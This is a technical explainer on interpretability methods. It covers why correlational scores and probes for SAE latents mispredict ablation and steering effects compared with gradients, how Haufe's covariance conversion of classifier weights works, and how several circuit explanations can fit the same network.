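Many researchers look for SAE latents whose activations correlate with some behaviour, then intervene by ablating those latents or by steering the model, which means adding more of a latent's direction to the activations. In their study of SAE discovery scores, Guo and colleagues show that such observations generally don't determine what an intervention will do, however good the statistics.

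Suppose unit A has an activation of 1 on one prompt and 2 on another, while unit B is at 3 on both. The model's score for some answer is 5 on the first prompt and 6 on the second. At least three rules fit these observations:

| Rule for the score | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 1 after raising B from 3 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A + 4 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| A + 4 + 10 × (B − 3) | 5 | 6 | 15 |
| A + 4 − 10 × (B − 3) | 5 | 6 | −5 |

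Raising B could do nothing, greatly increase the score or greatly reduce it. Any statistic calculated from the two prompts would be the same in all three cases, because B never changed on its own.

Guo and colleagues prove a general version of this. If an edit pushes the activations in a direction in which the observed prompts never differed, the observations are compatible with an effect of any size, positive or negative. A set of $n$ prompts can differ in at most $n-1$ directions, and an LLM's activations have thousands. Guo and colleagues evaluated on groups of at most 11 prompts, where more than 99.9% of a typical steering edit lay outside the observed directions. A larger and more varied set of prompts would cover more directions and make the problem less severe.

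In a network, the researcher can compute the gradient, which is how sensitive the output is to each activation, instead of guessing. Attribution patching multiplies this gradient by the size of the edit to predict the edit's effect on the output. Guo and colleagues compared this prediction with one from a linear probe, which describes how the output varies with a latent's activation across prompts. Using the probe this way assumes that an intervention would follow the same relationship.

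They used four models, each with a sparse autoencoder for one layer, and 11 tasks that included naming capitals, giving antonyms and doing simple arithmetic. They selected latents with 7,063 prompts and evaluated them with another 1,755. For each task, they tested the latents' importance with a 5% target for the false discovery rate, as recommended in earlier sections. They then ablated the selected latents one at a time. The table shows how often each prediction had the right sign when the ablation had any effect, and the average size of its error, in standard deviations of the answer's log-probability.

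| Model | Right sign: gradient | Right sign: probe | Average error: gradient | Average error: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 92% | 21% | 0.026 | 0.329 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 91% | 22% | 0.097 | 0.216 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 93% | 17% | 0.082 | 0.196 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 35% | 0.009 | 0.308 |

The probe's results look worse than chance partly because of the scoring. The probe read only the last token of the prompt, so it predicted no change for latents that were active only on earlier tokens, and Guo and colleagues counted that as a wrong sign. When they gave probes the average over all positions, nearly all of these predictions of no change disappeared. But the new probes still overstated the effects that the gradients predicted, and gave a different sign from the gradients in 16% to 54% of cases, depending on the model and the type of average. Some of that disagreement may be noise.

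The gradient also had an advantage because it came from the same prompt as the ablation. Using the average gradient from similar prompts instead gave larger errors, between 0.032 and 0.115, but these were still well below the probe's.

Guo and colleagues attribute the gap between the two predictions to three causes. How the output varies across prompts can differ from the model's sensitivity on any one prompt. Other activations, including the same latent's activations at other tokens, vary with the latent, so the probe's estimate of the latent's effect includes their effects too. For ablations, the model may also be most sensitive to a latent on the prompts where the latent is most active.

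Their example with Gemma-2-9B shows that an importance ranking can mislead. For the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", ablating the top-ranked latent barely changed the probability of "Turkish". Ablating the 23rd-ranked latent raised it from 0.349 to 0.403, even though that edit was only a quarter as large. They chose this example after seeing the overall results, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

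The gradient is also limited, because it describes only small changes. For small steering steps, it had the right sign in all 380 cases tested, whereas the probe coefficients were typically 130 to 400 times too large. But when the steering step was five times a latent's highest observed activation, the gradient's prediction was off by more than half its own size for most of the latents selected with the importance test.

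In another comparison, they used gradients, correlations, rank tests or probe coefficients to choose sets of up to ten latents, then ablated each set on held-out prompts. The gradient sets had the largest effects in all 28 combinations of model and task. This is expected, because they chose those sets to have the largest predicted ablation effects. The result doesn't show that gradients are the best score for every purpose. Someone who wants to monitor a model for signs of a behaviour needs latents that correlate with the behaviour, whether or not ablating them would change anything.

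### The same confusion in brain imaging

Neuroscientists have also had to learn to interpret probes cautiously. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) explain in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* that a classifier can give a large weight to a voxel that contains none of the signal of interest.

In their simplest example, one channel records the signal plus a distraction, such as the heartbeat, and a second channel records only the distraction. Subtracting the second channel from the first recovers the signal perfectly. The best classifier therefore gives the channels weights of 1 and −1, which are equally large, though only the first channel contains the signal. In another example, the best classifier gives the channel without the signal twice the weight of the channel with it. The channel without the signal has a correlation of only 0.04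 with the correct labels on its own, but including it raises the classifier's correlation from 0.83 to 0.92.

This can also happen in a network, even though a network has no heartbeat and no measurement noise. Haufe and colleagues count any brain activity other than the process under study as noise, and networks have plenty of equivalent activity. Suppose neuron A becomes more active with both positive tone and longer text, while neuron B responds only to length. A probe for positive reviews would subtract B from A to cancel out the effect of length, giving both neurons large weights. Because B does help the probe, its weight would pass a permutation test that retrained the probe and would recur on held-out reviews, but it would be a mistake to call B a sentiment neuron.

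Haufe and colleagues propose a way to convert a linear classifier's weights into a pattern that shows where the signal appears. For a classifier with one output $\hat{s}$, the value for channel $i$ is proportional to

$$a_i = \operatorname{Cov}(x_i, \hat{s}),$$

where $x_i$ is the channel's activity. In the review example, $\hat{s}$ would be A − B, which is just the tone. If tone and length are unrelated, neuron B has a covariance of zero with it and drops out of the pattern.

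They tested this on 100 simulated datasets, each with 64 channels in a square grid. The signal appeared in two corners, and a strong distraction appeared in one of those corners and in a third. The table shows how well different values correlated with the signal's true pattern, where 1 is perfect.

| Values compared with the true pattern | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Classifier weights, no penalty | 0.44 |
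| Classifier weights, L1 penalty (sparse) | 0.65 |
| Classifier weights, L2 penalty | 0.76 |
| Weights after conversion, all three classifiers | 0.96–0.99 |
| Covariance of each channel with the label, no classifier | 0.96–0.99 |

All three classifiers gave large weights to the third corner, where there was no signal. Haufe and colleagues note that these weights were stable across datasets and would have been statistically significant. Using a sparse probe did not solve this problem, and a classifier was unnecessary if the aim was only to find where the signal appeared.

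Neuroimaging researchers still use the conversion. For example, *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome* applies it to a model that predicts behaviour from connections between brain regions. In interpretability, the conversion would help with claims about which units carry information. It also gives a reason to distrust rankings by probe weight, separate from the flaws that Antverg and Belinkov found.

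A covariance does not solve the problem that Guo and colleagues describe, because it also comes from observation alone. Haufe and colleagues introduce their subject with a surgeon who needs to know where it is safe to cut. Even a perfect map of the signal would not fully answer that, since a region can carry a signal that the patient does not need. Unlike the surgeon, a network researcher can make a trial cut and undo it, thousands of times if necessary. Methods designed for brain imaging have the least to offer when such trials are possible.

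### When several explanations fit the same network

Interventions also leave some questions open. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if enough data would determine it uniquely. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether explanations of neural networks are identifiable, using networks small enough to check every possible circuit.

In one experiment, a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each was trained to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Every possible part of the network was then run as a separate network, and 85 of these circuits computed XOR perfectly. On average, there were about 536 consistent ways to interpret a circuit's neurons as logic gates, such as "A and B".

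They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for it in the network. XOR can be computed as "A or B, but not both", or as "A without B, or B without A". For each version, they looked for neurons that could represent its intermediate steps. To test a match, they replaced the neurons' activations with values from another input and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each version, so even exact interventions did not settle which algorithm the network used.

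No network had only one circuit interpretation. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches for algorithms rose from 8 to 3,700.

These totals probably overstate the number of different explanations. If a circuit works, it also works with one harmless extra connection, and the method counts the two versions separately. Keeping only the smallest circuit might not leave just one explanation, because Méloux and colleagues report that simplicity did not single one out in their experiments. They also ask why a completely different explanation should be rejected because it needs one more neuron.

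Méloux and colleagues found that the number of explanations rose with the size of the network but fell as they trained a network on more tasks at once, up to about four. An LLM is far larger than these networks and performs far more tasks, so it is hard to know how many explanations to expect. In a network somewhat larger than these, which distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers but could not search the rest.

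More recent work has looked for the same problem in language models. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that changing the input prompts produced circuits with different parts but interchangeable functions in Pythia models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) also found different circuits for different versions of a task, but a circuit found with one version often worked poorly on another. The paper therefore suggests that the model uses several mechanisms for what researchers call one task. Both papers could be right about different tasks. Low overlap between two circuits' components fits either account, so a researcher has to test each circuit on the other's prompts to see which account applies.

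*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in language models from three families. Alternative explanations were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident, so how unique an explanation is may depend on the question. In one experiment, setting neurons to zero led to completely different conclusions about them than replacing their activations with values from other prompts.

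### Does this undermine selecting units at all?

Much of what researchers say about selected units still holds. If they report that zeroing ten particular neurons lowers accuracy on a given kind of question by 20 points, the true drop has a single value, which they can estimate better by testing more questions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, which shares several authors with the XOR study, also says that the effect of a fully specified intervention is identifiable, but that the claim that a component contains the mechanism is not, because other components may be able to do the same job.

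Although more than one set of units can work, not every set does. In the XOR network, most circuits did not compute XOR, and in LLMs, selected units often matter much more than random ones. But showing that a set of units works does not show that those units are the ones responsible, or that the units left out don't matter. A larger sample cannot show which of two explanations is right if both predict the same results for every input.

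Méloux and colleagues point out that some purposes don't require a unique explanation. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, for example, describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions, so physicists use whichever is more convenient. Likewise, neurons chosen only to predict or control a model's behaviour don't have to be the only set that would work.

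Redundancy can, however, hide units that matter. Suppose two attention heads can each supply the right name in the sentence about Mary and John, and the model needs only one of them. Ablating either head alone changes nothing, so both score zero and neither is selected, even though ablating both would make the model fail. Changing the cutoff or adding more prompts would not correct these false negatives.

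A researcher could find such pairs by ablating two units at a time, but Gemma 3 4B has about 61 billion pairs of neurons. Testing them all would take an enormous amount of computing, and the Bonferroni cutoff would be a p-value of about one in a trillion. Three or more units can also back one another up, and a search of every pair would miss those groups.
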